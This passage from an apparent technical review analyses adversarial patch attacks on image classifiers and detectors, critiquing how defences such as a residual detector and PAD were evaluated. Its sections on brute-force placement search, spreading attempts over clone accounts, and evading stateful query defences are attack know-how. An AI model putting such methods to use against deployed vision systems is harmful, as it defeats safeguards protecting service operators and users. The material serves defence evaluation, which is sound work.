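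Using the same patch for every image, as Zheng and colleagues do throughout their main dataset, may be another limitation. If the adaptive patches were also universal, a single pattern had to blend in with a red coat, a striped shirt and a dark jacket. An attacker who makes a separate patch for each image has a much easier task. Arvinte and colleagues' full-knowledge test allowed this, as did PatchZero's ImageNet tests.

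PAD may also do well because it covers so much of the image. Zheng and colleagues found that it tends to mistake large areas of background for patches, which makes it less likely to miss a real one. On clean test images, this lowered AP only from 92.70% to 91.41%. But when they printed patches and photographed them with a phone, PAD often mistook the people themselves for patches, and many of the other defences did better.

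PAD also takes a long time to test because it needs about 32 seconds per image. An attack with 10,000 steps, as in the unrestricted attack on the residual detector, would take nearly four days for one patch on one image. A determined attacker might accept that, but a researcher comparing nine defences on 11 models could not. A defence can therefore look robust because nobody has had the computing time to attack it properly.

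The attack on DIFFender averaged gradients over repeated runs to deal with the defence's random choices, but the supplement does not give the number of runs. This matters because averaging over 40 runs made the attack on the ME-Net defence much stronger. DIFFender takes about 12 seconds per image, so 40 runs would take about eight minutes for each step of the attack.

The argument for Zmask and Jedi is similar to the one Arvinte and colleagues made about smooth patches. If a patch works by producing strong responses in the network, an attacker who suppresses those responses also weakens the patch. The same argument could have been made for Local Gradient Smoothing, which looks for sharp pixel differences, but attackers found patches that worked without them. Only strong attacks designed to avoid a property can show whether patches need it. Against Zmask and Jedi, Zheng and colleagues repeated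 the designers' own attacks instead of developing new ones.

A defence that loses little under adaptive attack can also have been weak to begin with, so one that starts at 57% and barely declines may still protect less than one that falls from 76% to 65%. Zmask, Jedi and DIFFender had the three lowest averages against ready-made patches, and Zmask's AP was only 6.43% for one combination of patch and object detection model.

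Patches designed to evade one defence can show whether another was tested too weakly. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried their patches for SpaNN on versions of Jedi and Themis, another patch defence, that raise an alarm. Detection rates were well below those in the original papers' adaptive tests, although the patches had not been optimised against either defence. Some of the missed patches were probably harmless, however, which makes the result less damaging to Jedi and Themis. Many patches designed to evade SpaNN no longer affected the model's output, and both versions usually miss such patches because they raise an alarm only if covering the suspected patch changes that output.

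The corresponding test in *Saliuitl* avoids this problem because its recovery rate counts only images where the patch fooled the undefended model. Patches made to evade Saliuitl also reduced PAD's recovery rate, although they were made without knowledge of PAD. An attacker who knows PAD could use the same patches, so a good adaptive attack on PAD should do at least as much damage, but Zheng and colleagues' attack had little effect. The two studies used different images, models and measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but together they suggest that PAD appears robust partly because the attack was weak. A more convincing test would make a separate patch for each image, approximate the gradients of PAD's search for suspicious regions, and include the patches that worked against Saliuitl among its starting points.

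## Trying every patch position: the brute-force attack

Most of the tests described so far gave each patch one position per image or averaged the results over several random positions. But an attacker whose patch is detected in one corner can make another for a different corner, and only one of them has to work. Arvinte and colleagues tested the residual detector against this strategy, as used by the attacker who only suspects that there is a detector. Their example is someone who spams a face-tagging service from many cloned accounts, each of which could upload the same photograph with the patch in a different place.

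### The search, step by step

For an image x with true label y, the attacker repeats four steps:

1. Pick a new placement.
2. Build a patch there that makes the classifier err, ignoring the detector.
3. Submit the patched image to the real system.
4. Stop if the system gives a wrong label and raises no alarm. Otherwise return to step 1, unless no placements remain.

For step 2, Arvinte and colleagues used unrestricted PGD, which needs the classifier's gradients but not the detector's. The wavelet denoiser, which makes the full-knowledge attack difficult, therefore does not hinder this step.

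The attacker doesn't need a query interface either, because they can prepare every image beforehand instead of using each response to choose the next image, as a query attack does. They use the system's response only to decide when to stop. An attacker who cannot see the response can submit the whole set, and the attack succeeds if any one image gets through.

The test judges each image by its worst placement. If x_l is the image with the patch at placement l, F is the classifier and L is the set of placements, the image counts as compromised when

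F(x_l) ≠ y and x_l raises no alarm, for at least one l in L

Chiang and colleagues define accuracy under attack similarly for classifiers without a detector. An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly for every permitted patch at every permitted position. Nobody can try every patch, because even a 6 × 6 colour patch has 108 values. The brute-force attack tries one patch per position, so an image that the classifier labels correctly throughout the attack might still be misclassified with a better patch at one of those positions.

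### Why the blind spots depend on position

The image around the patch affects both of the residual detector's checks. In a photograph of a truck, a patch over the cab hides evidence for the right answer and adds evidence for a wrong one, while a patch in the sky can only add evidence for a wrong one. The patch over the cab may therefore make the classifier more confident in its mistake and pass the confidence check more easily. A patch might also be harder for the residual network to recognise among the truck's edges than against a plain sky. Arvinte and colleagues found that patches stood out even in the middle of the frame, but they averaged the residuals over 200 images, which can hide exceptions.

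Moving the patch by a single pixel can also matter. Standard wavelet transforms divide the image along a fixed grid, so the same patch produces different components depending on how it lines up with that grid.

Training on randomly placed patches does not necessarily remove these blind spots. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) points out that training a classifier this way rarely includes patches in the most harmful positions. The same probably applies to the residual detector, which was trained on randomly placed patches that targeted only the classifier.

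Trying every position also gives the attacker many attempts at making a patch, because PGD starts from a random point and produces a different pattern each time. Repeated attempts at one placement would therefore give the attacker some of the same advantage. To separate the effect of repetition from that of position, a tester could run PGD several hundred times at a single placement and compare the result with one run at each of several hundred placements.

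### How many placements there are

An n × n patch in an m × m image can start in any of m − n + 1 columns and as many rows. The number of placements is therefore

(m − n + 1)²

For a 6 × 6 patch in a CIFAR-10 image, this is 27² = 729.

The largest patch that Arvinte and colleagues allow, 8 × 8 pixels, has only 625 placements. In principle these also cover every smaller patch, because an attacker can leave some of the 64 pixels unchanged. But PGD changes nearly every pixel inside the mask at each step, so an attacker using it might find more blind spots by trying smaller rectangles separately. The detector's training patches had sides of 4 to 8 pixels, and rectangles of those sizes have 18,225 placements in total.

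Larger images give the attacker many more patch positions to choose from. A 50 × 50 patch in a 224 × 224 image, a standard size for ImageNet classifiers, has 175² = 30,625 possible positions.

### Near-perfect detection on average

Before the brute-force test, Arvinte and colleagues measured the detector's average performance against the same kind of attack. They chose 128 random placements and attacked 256 images at each, or 32,768 attempts for each attack strength. They turned off the confidence check (κ_det = 0).

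They summarised the results as ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The last column of the table shows the false positive rate when the detector's threshold is set to catch 95% of attacks.

| PGD patch | Fooled the classifier | ROC-AUC | False positives at 95% detection |
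|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 8/255 | 15.89% | 93.38% | 25.75% |
| ε = 16/255 | 25.55% | 98.20% | 6.67% |
| ε = 64/255 | 62.77% | 99.95% | 0.03% |
| Unrestricted | 82.21% | 99.99% | 0.00% |

The brute-force test used unrestricted patches on 200 test images. With κ_det = 3, the attacker found an evading placement in 92% of images, all but 16 of the 200. With κ_det = 8, the attacker found one in only about half the images, but the system also raised an alarm on 17% of clean images.

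The confidence check can only add alarms, so it does not explain why the brute-force result is so much worse. Part of the explanation is that ROC-AUC measures how well the detector ranks images, not how many attacks it misses at its threshold. Suppose the detector misses 0.35% of attacks, and these score higher than 97% of clean images. If all the other attacks score higher than every clean image, the ROC-AUC is still 99.99%.

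### How rare misses add up

The main explanation is the number of attempts. If the detector misses a patch with probability p at each placement, and misses at different placements are independent, the chance of at least one miss in N placements is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a detector catches 99.65% of patches (p = 0.35%), the attacker has a 3% chance of success after 10 placements, 30% after 100 and 92% after 729. Trying 729 placements per image could therefore compromise 92% of images.

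The result for κ_det = 8 corresponds to a miss rate of about 0.10%. By the same calculation, the higher threshold removes nearly three quarters of the misses, but half the images are still compromised. To protect 95% of images over 729 placements, the detector could miss at most about one patch in 14,000. A test of 32,768 random attempts would then contain only two or three misses, too few to estimate the miss rate precisely.

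The improvement at κ_det = 8 also depends on the attacker not aiming for high confidence. Raising the threshold can only turn missed patches into detected ones. So in the roughly 42% of images that became protected, every patch that had escaped detection at κ_det = 3 left a gap of between 3 and 8 between the two largest logits. Untargeted PGD lowers the true class's score but does not directly widen that gap. An attacker who suspects a confidence check could instead run a targeted attack until one wrong class leads by 8 or more. Some positions would no longer produce a working patch, but the share of protected images could still fall well below half.

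The patches that escape seem to produce unusually low classifier confidence. When Arvinte and colleagues ranked images by the classifier's confidence alone, the ROC-AUC was 46.38% against unrestricted PGD, so the classifier was generally about as confident on attacked images as on clean ones. If the escaping patches were typical, raising κ_det to 8 should have caught only a modest share of them, as it did with clean images.

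An attacker may do better with restricted patches than with unrestricted ones. With ε = 16/255, only about a quarter of patches fooled the classifier, but a detector that caught 95% of those would raise false alarms on 6.67% of clean images. The 5% it missed would be about 1.3% of all attempts. An attacker with hundreds of placements to try can accept a low success rate per attempt in return for patches that are harder to detect. Arvinte and colleagues do not report a brute-force test with these restricted patches.

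### What the 92% leaves open

The paper does not state how many placements the attacker tried or how large the patch was in the brute-force test. It describes the search as covering all possible locations, but the average test with PGD used 128 random locations and the Carlini-Wagner tests used 40. Both details greatly affect what the result implies about the detector. The table shows the miss rate that would compromise 92% of images at different numbers of placements, assuming misses are independent.

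| Placements per image | Miss rate per placement |
|---|---|
| 40 | 6.1% |
| 128 | 2.0% |
| 625 | 0.40% |
| 729 | 0.35% |

As a rough comparison, about 0.7% of the zero-knowledge Carlini-Wagner attack's unrestricted attempts fooled the classifier without being detected. At that rate, 729 independent placements would compromise 99% of images. The attacks differ too much to infer how many placements the brute-force test used, but the comparison makes a result as high as 92% unsurprising.

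Misses are probably not independent, since some images are easier to attack than others. Once one patch placement evades the detector on an image, further evading placements do not change the worst-case result. If every compromised image had 50 evading placements out of 729, the detector would miss 6.3% of attempts, compared with 0.13% if each had exactly one. The worst-case result would be 92% of images compromised in both cases, but an attacker limited to a few attempts would succeed far more often in the first.

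It is also unclear whether a patch had to fool the classifier to count as a miss. Arvinte and colleagues call an image compromised if a single location leads to a "missed detection". Unrestricted PGD failed to fool the classifier in about 18% of attempts in the average test. A patch that neither fools the classifier nor raises an alarm should not count as a successful attack. Arvinte and colleagues kept only successful patches when training and validating the detector, so they may have done the same here. If they did not, the 92% is too high as a measure of successful attacks.

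The paper also does not state whether the classifier had labelled the images in this test correctly before the attack. It specifies this for several other tests, but here it mentions only a subset of the test set. At the classifier's accuracy of 89.95%, about 20 of 200 randomly chosen images would already be misclassified. These would be easier targets because the attacker would only need to avoid the alarm.

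### Moving one patch over the image

An exhaustive search takes less computation if the attacker makes one patch and tries it at every position. Making a new patch for each position is, in principle, at least as strong an attack, because the attacker can still use the original patch wherever it works best. But reusing one patch lets researchers attribute any change in the result to its position.

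Another option is to search for the position first. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) tries a rectangle at each position, picks the best position, and then runs PGD there. This requires one run of the classifier per position instead of a whole attack at each, but the best position for the original rectangle may not be the best for the finished patch.

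The largest search with fixed patches is PatchMap, from *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Kimhi and Mendelson, 2025). Its patches come from *ImageNet-Patch*, a public collection that Pintor, Angioni and colleagues created so that other researchers would not have to make their own. Kimhi and colleagues used two of them, "Plate" and "Guitar", each named after the class it was meant to make a classifier predict. They pasted each patch onto ImageNet photographs at three sizes, moving it two pixels at a time, and recorded the prediction of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. There was no detector, and any change from the correct label counted as a success.

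One of the journal's reviewers objected that PatchMap was essentially a brute-force evaluation of existing patches. Kimhi and colleagues replied that they kept the patches fixed to separate the effect of position from the effect of the patch's content. The table compares random placement with the best position for each image.

| Patch | Size in pixels | Share of image | Fooled at random placement | Fooled at best placement |
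|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 × 50 | 5.0% | 39% | 84% |
| Plate | 25 × 25 | 1.2% | 19% | 79% |
| Plate | 10 × 10 | 0.2% | not reported | 69% |
| Guitar | 50 × 50 | 5.0% | 32% | 94% |
| Guitar | 25 × 25 | 1.2% | 19% | 82% |
| Guitar | 10 × 10 | 0.2% | not reported | 71% |

Halving the width of the Plate patch halved its success rate at random placements, but reduced its success rate at the best placement only from 84% to 79%. A test with random placements could make small patches look much less dangerous than they are. It could also rank patches in the wrong order. At the largest size, Plate did better than Guitar at random placements, but Guitar succeeded on more images at the best placement.

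Without a control, it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the patches' adversarial content. A plain grey square would also cause some errors if it covered an object's identifying features. The patches may also have lost much of their pattern when Kimhi and colleagues shrank them to 10 × 10. Running the same search with a grey square would show how much the pattern adds.

### Problems with PatchMap's numbers

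The paper gives conflicting figures for the size of the experiment. Its comparison with other datasets lists 2,000 images, two patches, three sizes and 12,544 positions, which makes 150,528,000 runs of the classifier. Elsewhere it describes using all 50,000 validation images and ten patches, which would make about 19 billion combinations, but it reports only 110 million runs. It says it left out placements that extend beyond the image, but that could not eliminate 99% of the combinations. The preprint by Kimhi and colleagues also claims to cover all 50,000 images.

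The smaller experiment is more plausible. Its 12,544 positions form a 112 × 112 grid, including some where the patch would extend beyond the image's edge. A 50 × 50 patch fits inside the image at only 7,744 positions on a two-pixel grid. Counting only the placements that fit, at all three sizes, gives about 118 million runs, close to the 110 million in the text.

The text also states that a 10 × 10 patch covers 2% of the image. It actually covers 100 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.2%, so the patches that fooled about 70% of images at their best positions were a tenth of the stated size.

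The source of the 84% is less certain. Kimhi and colleagues first tried all ten patches on 50 random images and kept the two with the highest success rates at their best positions. Plate scored 84% and Guitar 94%, exactly as in the main table. This could be a coincidence, or the main table may repeat the figures from the smaller trial. If it does, the margin of error on the 84% is about ten percentage points, because the trial used only 50 images. The two strongest patches also give higher results than a typical patch would, although even the weakest of the ten succeeded on 76% of the trial images.

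Skipping every other pixel may also have missed some vulnerable positions. Kimhi and colleagues found that a one-pixel grid gave the same results in their trial, and attribute this to ResNet-50's first layer, which also moves across the image two pixels at a time. But that is a reason to expect different results, because moving a patch two pixels mostly just shifts its effect on the layer's output by one place, while moving it one pixel changes how the layer samples the patch. The trial supports the coarser grid for 50 × 50 patches, but they did not repeat it for 10 × 10 patches, where one pixel is a larger part of the pattern.

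### Some images resist at every position

PatchMap also shows that a patch's results at different positions can be far from independent. If they were independent, a patch that fooled the classifier 39% of the time would fool 99% of images within ten positions. Yet for 16% of images, the large Plate patch failed at every position in the grid. Some images are vulnerable in many places and others in none. If the residual detector's misses also cluster on certain images, its average miss rate must be higher than the 0.35% calculated for 729 independent placements.

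*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) reports that patches trained and tested at random locations do nearly as well as patches at the "maximal location", the part of the image that matters most to the classifier according to its gradients. This does not necessarily mean that position is unimportant, because the maximal location is not the best position from an exhaustive search. PatchMap's shortcut, which places the patch over the most recognisable object, also gains only a few percentage points over random placement. Both results suggest that the worst position is hard to guess from the image, so a tester may have to try many positions to find it.

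## What the search costs and when an attacker can afford it

An attacker who has the detector's weights can test many patch placements offline, using only computing time. An attacker without the weights also has to submit the patches to the live system to find out which ones pass, and each patch the detector catches may raise an alarm.

### Computing time

The full-knowledge test that Arvinte and colleagues ran with unrestricted patches took

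256 images × 40 placements × 10,000 iterations = 102,400,000

gradient steps, plus about 20 million runs of the denoiser. Covering all 729 placements of a 6 × 6 patch would take about 18 times as many steps, or 1.9 billion. (The paper counts 676 placements, which leaves out one row and one column for a patch of that size.) On a computer that manages 1,000 steps a second, the test would take 28 hours with 40 placements and about three weeks with 729.

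An attacker needs much less time than a tester, because the attacker needs only one image. At the same speed, trying all 729 placements on that image takes about two hours, and the attacker can stop at the first success.

A tester who only wants the worst case can also stop searching an image once the attack succeeds on it. After 40 placements, at least one had succeeded on 87.8% of the images, which left about 31 that resisted. Trying the other 689 placements on those 31 images would take about 210 million steps, twice as many as the original test. Arvinte and colleagues thought a full search would probably raise the success rate to exactly 100%, and they could have checked this with a moderate amount of compute.

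The brute-force attack that ignores the detector needs even less computation. The paper does not give the number of steps for this attack, but at 100 per patch, as in another of the paper's experiments, trying 729 placements on each of 200 images would take about 15 million steps, a seventh of the number in the full-knowledge test.

A search with a limited number of steps must divide them between trying more positions and running longer at each. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* compares two attacks that each used 3,000 steps per image. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on randomly placed adversarial patches, thirty random placements with 100 steps each raised the error rate from 9.1% to 33.0%, while three placements with 1,000 steps each raised it to 57.2%. The short runs therefore missed about half of the images that the long runs broke. Against a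 classifier trained on patches of random noise, the short runs did slightly better, with an error rate of 99.4% compared with 97.5%. So a search with short runs can cover many positions and still badly underestimate an attacker, especially if the model has been trained to resist patches.

### Moving the patch during the attack

The same paper describes a search that changes the position and the pixels together:

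1. Place the patch at random and fill it with random pixels.
2. Take one gradient step on the pixels.
3. Shift the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and compute the classifier's loss at each new position.
4. Move the patch to the position with the highest loss, or leave it where it is if no move raises the loss.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Computing the loss takes one forward pass through the classifier, so testing four directions raises the number of forward passes per step from one to five. Testing only one random direction raises it to two. Computing time grows by less than these factors because each step also needs a backward pass to get the gradient. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, which is typical, a step takes about 2.3 times as long as it would with a fixed patch when testing four directions, and about 1.3 times as long when testing one.

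The table shows error rates for 8 × 8 patches, which had to stay out of the central 10 × 10 pixels. In most rows, an image counts as broken if any of 33 runs succeeded. In the row with three runs, each run had only 50 steps.

| Classifier | Runs | Fixed position | Random position | One-direction moves | Four-direction moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 33 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
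| CIFAR-10, trained on random placements | 33 | 51.0% | 60.9% | 61.5% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on random placements | 3 | 13.2% | 16.8% | 26.3% | 25.7% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 33 | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| Traffic signs, trained on random placements | 33 | 3.4% | 11.3% | 15.6% | 16.4% |

Random placement made the ordinary traffic-sign classifier fail on nearly every image, but a test at one fixed position would have made it look safe. Part of the difference comes from the number of positions tried, since the random attack used a new position in each of its 33 runs.

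Moving the patch helped most when the attacker had few runs. On the CIFAR-10 classifier trained on random placements, it raised the error by about nine percentage points with three runs but only about two with 33, because many random starts already find most of the good positions. With three runs, the gain justified the extra computing. Doubling the steps at random positions instead raised the error only to 18.1% and took more computing than the one-direction moves.

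The search can easily get stuck. It never accepts a move that lowers the loss, even if a much better position lies beyond, and because it moves in steps of two pixels, it can reach only a quarter of all positions from a given start. It would also take more compute against the residual detector, because a full-knowledge attacker would have to denoise the image at each position tested. That would undo much of the saving from denoising only every fifth step.

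### Predicting a good position

An attacker can also choose the position before making any attempt. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* does this with a segmentation network, which estimates what kind of object each pixel belongs to. Subtracting each pixel's "background" probability from 1 gives a map of where the objects are. The method slides a window the size of the patch over this map and picks the position with the highest total. It needs no access to the attacked classifier.

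With the 50 × 50 "Plate" patch on ResNet-50, this rule succeeded on 46% of images, compared with 39% at random positions and 32% at a preset offset from the centre. The exhaustive search found a working position on 84%, so the rule closed only about a sixth of the gap between random and best placement. With the "Guitar" patch, it gained only four percentage points over random placement. The paper reports an average gain of 8 percentage points over random placement for the large Plate patch, but its results for the four ordinary classifiers average 6.5.

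The gain may be small partly because the segmentation network was trained on 20 kinds of object, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The network may treat an object it doesn't recognise as background. The researchers also found that the most vulnerable positions usually lay on the object, but large parts of the object were not especially vulnerable.

In *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023) use one face recognition model to learn where a patch is likely to work against another. They place ordinary cartoon stickers on photographs of faces and change only the position and rotation. In a first experiment, they tried every position on a grid for 100 faces and found that the positions that worked formed clusters. The clusters overlapped between models, so an attacker could use those learned on one model against another.

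To avoid repeating the grid search for every face, Wei and colleagues trained a network that takes a photograph and predicts five regions where a sticker is likely to work. Its training rewards positions that fool the attacker's own model, and spreading the regions out so that they don't shrink to a single point. The attacker then queries the real model in one of two ways. A Bayesian search uses the results so far to estimate which position within the regions to try next. The other method moves and reshapes the regions based on which sampled positions worked best.

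The table gives the success rate and the number of queries on 1,000 faces, using regions learned on the FaceNet model. The earlier method does not use such regions and searches for a single position.

| Attacked model | Earlier method | Bayesian search | Moving the regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 43.7%, 1,743 queries | 36.7%, 895 | 53.2%, 571 |
| CosFace | 61.6%, 920 | 47.4%, 579 | 65.5%, 371 |
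| SphereFace | 31.3%, 2,950 | 44.5%, 639 | 61.9%, 392 |
| MobileFaceNet | 65.9%, 801 | 90.6%, 73 | 96.2%, 71 |

Moving the regions gave the best results on all four models. The Bayesian search used fewer queries than the earlier method but succeeded less often on ArcFace and CosFace, perhaps because it covers only regions learned on a different model.

Wei and colleagues define the query figure as the average over all attacked images, but that cannot be right, because the Bayesian search was limited to 500 queries per image and some of its figures are above 500. The numbers fit the total number of queries divided by the number of successes. If they were calculated that way, a successful Bayesian search on ArcFace took only about 33 queries, and most of the 895 queries reported per success were used on images where the search failed. An attacker who can choose among several photographs would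 then do better to give up early on one where the search is not succeeding and try the next.

### Spending the budget on promising positions

Other searches start with many positions and gradually concentrate on the better ones. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) treats placement as a bandit problem, in which the attack must learn which positions work best while trying them. The attack, PatchBandit, has access only to an object detection model's confidence scores and tries to make the model miss the main object.

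PatchBandit divides the image into a grid and describes each position by four numbers, such as its overlap with the nearest object and how textured the area is. It assumes that a weighted sum of these numbers predicts how much a patch there will lower the object's score. In each round, it draws a set of weights at random from those that fit the results so far and picks the position with the largest predicted drop. It then tries random variations of the patch at that position, shifts the pixels towards the better ones, and updates its estimate of the weights. The draws vary widely when there are few results, so the attack tries many different positions early on and later settles on those that have worked. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch.

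The attack suppressed the main object in 77.5% of images for YOLOv5, 89.7% for Faster R-CNN and 59.1% for YOLOS. A variant that ignored the four numbers achieved 78.9%, 89.6% and 61.3%, so using them did not make the attack more successful. Using them halved the median number of queries on Faster R-CNN, from 353 to 177, but made little difference on the other two detectors. An outside attacker would have trouble computing the numbers exactly as PatchBandit does, because the overlap uses the object's true position from the dataset's labels.

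MohajerAnsari and colleagues report two median query counts for YOLOv5, 49 in one place and 1,079 in another. The larger number equals 49 × 22 + 1, and the same formula links the paper's two figures for Faster R-CNN, 8 and 177. The smaller numbers are therefore probably rounds of 22 queries each, with one extra query for the clean image. The paper's claimed improvement of over three orders of magnitude comes from comparing the 49 with an earlier attack's 110,000 queries. With 1,079 queries, the improvement is about a hundredfold.

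A simpler method is to test several positions briefly. In *InfraPatch*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) attack models that classify or describe infrared images, with full access to the models' weights. They draw five random positions and optimise a patch for ten steps at each, stopping as soon as one succeeds. If none does, they continue at the position with the lowest attack loss for up to 290 more steps.

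Compared with a single random position, the trials raised the success rate from 88.48% to 95.15% on CLIP, an image classifier, and from 75.67% to 86.00% on BLIP-2, which writes captions. On a third model, random placement already succeeded almost every time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite equal, because the trials allowed up to 340 steps per image instead of 300. The extra steps probably explain little of the gain, but the paper has no test with equal step limits.

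A similar method could cover every placement on the residual detector. Running 100 steps at each of 729 placements and then 10,000 steps at the best ten would take 172,900 steps per image, compared with 400,000 in the test by Arvinte and colleagues. It could miss a placement that looks poor after 100 steps but would have worked after 10,000.

These searches can miss a placement that works, so their success rates are lower bounds on the worst case. A tester can estimate how much a shortcut misses by running the exhaustive search on a small sample of images. Testing 20 images at all 729 placements would take about 146 million steps on the residual detector, 1.4 times as many as the original test. If the shortcut finds a working placement for 12 of the 20 images and the exhaustive search finds one for 18, the shortcut's success rate on the remaining images is probably much too low as well.

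### How many alarms to expect

An attacker who has the classifier but not the detector can check at home whether a patch fools the classifier and discard those that don't. Each patch submitted then either succeeds or raises an alarm. If a share p of these patches evades the detector and the attacker tries them in random order, the expected number of alarms before the first success is

(1 − p) / p

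If one in five placements evades the detector, the attacker should expect to raise four alarms before succeeding. The attacker might succeed on the first attempt, but has an 11% chance of raising at least ten alarms first. If only one of 729 placements evades, the attacker should expect 364 alarms.

The residual detector's results give rough values of p. The values in the table depend on the assumptions that the detector's reported accuracy under attack is the share of successful patches it caught, and that the transfer test counted only patches that had evaded the substitute.

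| Attacker and patch | Patches that evade | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector, unrestricted patch | 1.45% | 68 |
| Unaware of the detector, restricted patch | 14.38% | 6 |
| Trained a substitute detector | 15.22% | 6 |
| Has the detector's weights | tested privately | 0 |

Restricting the patch reduces the expected number of alarms about as much as training a substitute does, and it requires no knowledge of the detector. By contrast, if the brute-force attack needed all 729 placements to compromise 92% of images, it would have raised more than 200 alarms for each image it compromised.

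These averages hide differences between images. Suppose two in five placements evade the detector on half of the photographs and none do on the other half. The average is still one in five, but the attacker expects 1.5 alarms before succeeding on a photograph from the first half and never succeeds on one from the second. So an attacker who must use a particular photograph may face far more alarms than the average suggests, while one who can choose the photograph may face fewer.

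### What a submission and an alarm cost

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, study attacks in which some queries cost more than others. Their example is a social network that filters explicit images. If the filter flags an upload, the user may lose the account, whereas an unflagged upload costs very little. They measure the total as

total cost = c × (flagged queries) + (unflagged queries)

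where c is the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one. Most query attacks assume c = 1 and just count queries. Earlier "stealthy" attacks treat unflagged queries as free.

Both assumptions can be badly wrong. Salmani and colleagues report that X allows 2,400 posts a day per account but suspends an account after about five to ten violations. Standard label-only attacks get about half their queries flagged, so with a limit of ten violations they would lose an account after about 20 posts. A stealthy attack might make only 100 flagged queries but a million unflagged ones. The flagged queries would use up ten accounts, and the unflagged ones about 400 more if the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches its daily limit. On these figures, one flagged query uses up as much of an account as 240 unflagged ones.

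Salmani and colleagues adapt the attack to choose queries that are less likely to be flagged when c is high. This reduced the total cost or the size of the change to the image by up to 40% in some settings. A placement search on the residual detector would benefit less from this, because an attacker who has the classifier submits only patches that might succeed, and every failure raises an alarm.

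Arvinte and colleagues' example of someone flooding a face-tagging service from clone accounts fits this way of counting. If the service closed an account after ten alarms, an attacker who expects 68 alarms would need about seven accounts, and an attacker who expects six alarms would often need only one account. The brute-force attack would need more than 20 accounts per photograph. Opening these accounts is a nuisance but hardly prohibitive, unless each one requires something scarce, such as a verified identity.

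The detector's false alarms limit how strict the service can be. With κ_det = 8, the setting that protected half of the images from the brute-force attack, 17% of clean images raised an alarm. An ordinary user would reach ten alarms after about 59 photographs. The service could instead look for an unusually high proportion of alarms, since ten in a row would almost never happen by chance. However, an attacker who spreads the attempts over many accounts would be harder to notice.

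### Systems that remember earlier submissions

A service can also look for the search itself. A stateful defence records earlier submissions and raises an alarm when a new one resembles them too closely or continues a suspicious pattern. Two images from a brute-force search with a 6 × 6 patch are nearly identical, because they differ in at most 72 of their 1,024 pixels.

Ali, Azad and colleagues examine three such defences in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. AdvQDet summarises each image as a list of numbers and compares that list with those stored for earlier images. If two lists are similar enough, it flags the new image and returns the label it gave the earlier one. QPA links similar images into networks and looks for networks with an abnormal structure. GWAD looks at the differences between consecutive submissions, because attacks change an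 image in characteristic ways from one query to the next.

How much such a defence helps against a placement search depends on how quickly it reacts. The AdvQDet paper reports a first detection after three queries, and the QPA paper reports 17.8 for Square Attack. Suppose the attacker can make two submissions before AdvQDet detects the search and 17 before QPA does. If one placement in five evades the patch detector, the attacker has a 36% chance of finding one in time against AdvQDet and a 98% chance against QPA. If 1.45% evade it, the chances fall to 3% and 22%. However, the reported query counts come from tests of other attacks, and a search that leaves most of the photograph unchanged might be easier to detect.

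Memory is a practical problem. AdvQDet needs about 95 gigabytes to store 100 queries for each of a million users, and the AdvQDet paper does not discuss how often a service would have to delete old records. QPA clears its records every 24 hours. The QPA paper estimates that an attacker working around these resets would still need an average of 333 days, but Ali and colleagues argue that a patient attacker with several accounts and a better attack could succeed sooner.

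False alarms could be a problem here too, and AdvQDet does not report how often its defence flags innocent images. On a face-tagging service, many people upload almost the same photograph of a wedding or a football team. A defence that flags the second copy would annoy many users and could give them the wrong label.

The designers of each of the three defences had reported that a leading adaptive attack never succeeded against it. Ali and colleagues got past all three, in one case with a new attack that makes successive submissions look less alike. Randomly cropping and resizing each image before classifying it reduced attack success against the defences by up to 26.5%. Random cropping might also hinder a placement search, because the patch would no longer reach the classifier at the exact position the attacker chose.

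A stateful defence does nothing against an attacker who needs only one submission. This includes anyone who has the detector's weights, or whose substitute model happens to be good enough for the patch to transfer.

### When the worst case over placements is realistic

The brute-force result assumes that an attacker can fail hundreds of times without consequences. This may be nearly true for someone uploading files to a website with free accounts. At an airport gate where an alarm brings a guard, the first failure probably ends the attack. If one placement in five evades detection, the relevant success rate there is 20%, even if every image has a placement that works. The worst case is realistic at the gate only if the attacker can find the right placement beforehand, which requires the detector's weights, a good substitute model, or a similar device to practise on.

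The attacker must also put the patch exactly where the search found it, which is easy in an image file but hard with a printed patch. If a face 20 centimetres wide spans 200 pixels, an error of one millimetre moves the patch by one pixel, and turning the head moves it much further. Wei and colleagues photographed a volunteer wearing a sticker at the position their search had chosen. The attack succeeded in 85% of photographs taken from straight ahead, 79% with the head turned by up to 15 degrees, and 57% at up to 30 degrees. Changes in distance and lighting reduced success to about 60%. The test did not include a detector, so a patch could both work and escape detection in a smaller share of photographs.

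The physical test of PatchBandit was much smaller. MohajerAnsari and colleagues printed a patch for a bottle and reported four photographs. In two, YOLOv5 classified the bottle as a chair or a television. In the other two, which showed different bottles, it still detected a bottle but drew the box in the wrong place. The bottle scores in these two photographs were 0.41 and 0.81, so both attacks would have counted as failures in the digital tests, which required the object's score to fall below 0.10.

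On video, each frame shows the patch at a slightly different position and angle as a person walks past, which gives the attacker many placements without extra effort. It also gives the detector many chances to raise an alarm. If the patch evades detection in one frame out of five and the person is in view for 50 frames, about 40 frames will set off the alarm. To stay unnoticed, the attacker needs a patch that works at nearly every position it passes through, whereas the brute-force test counts an image as compromised if a single position works.

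## Guarantees that cover every patch position

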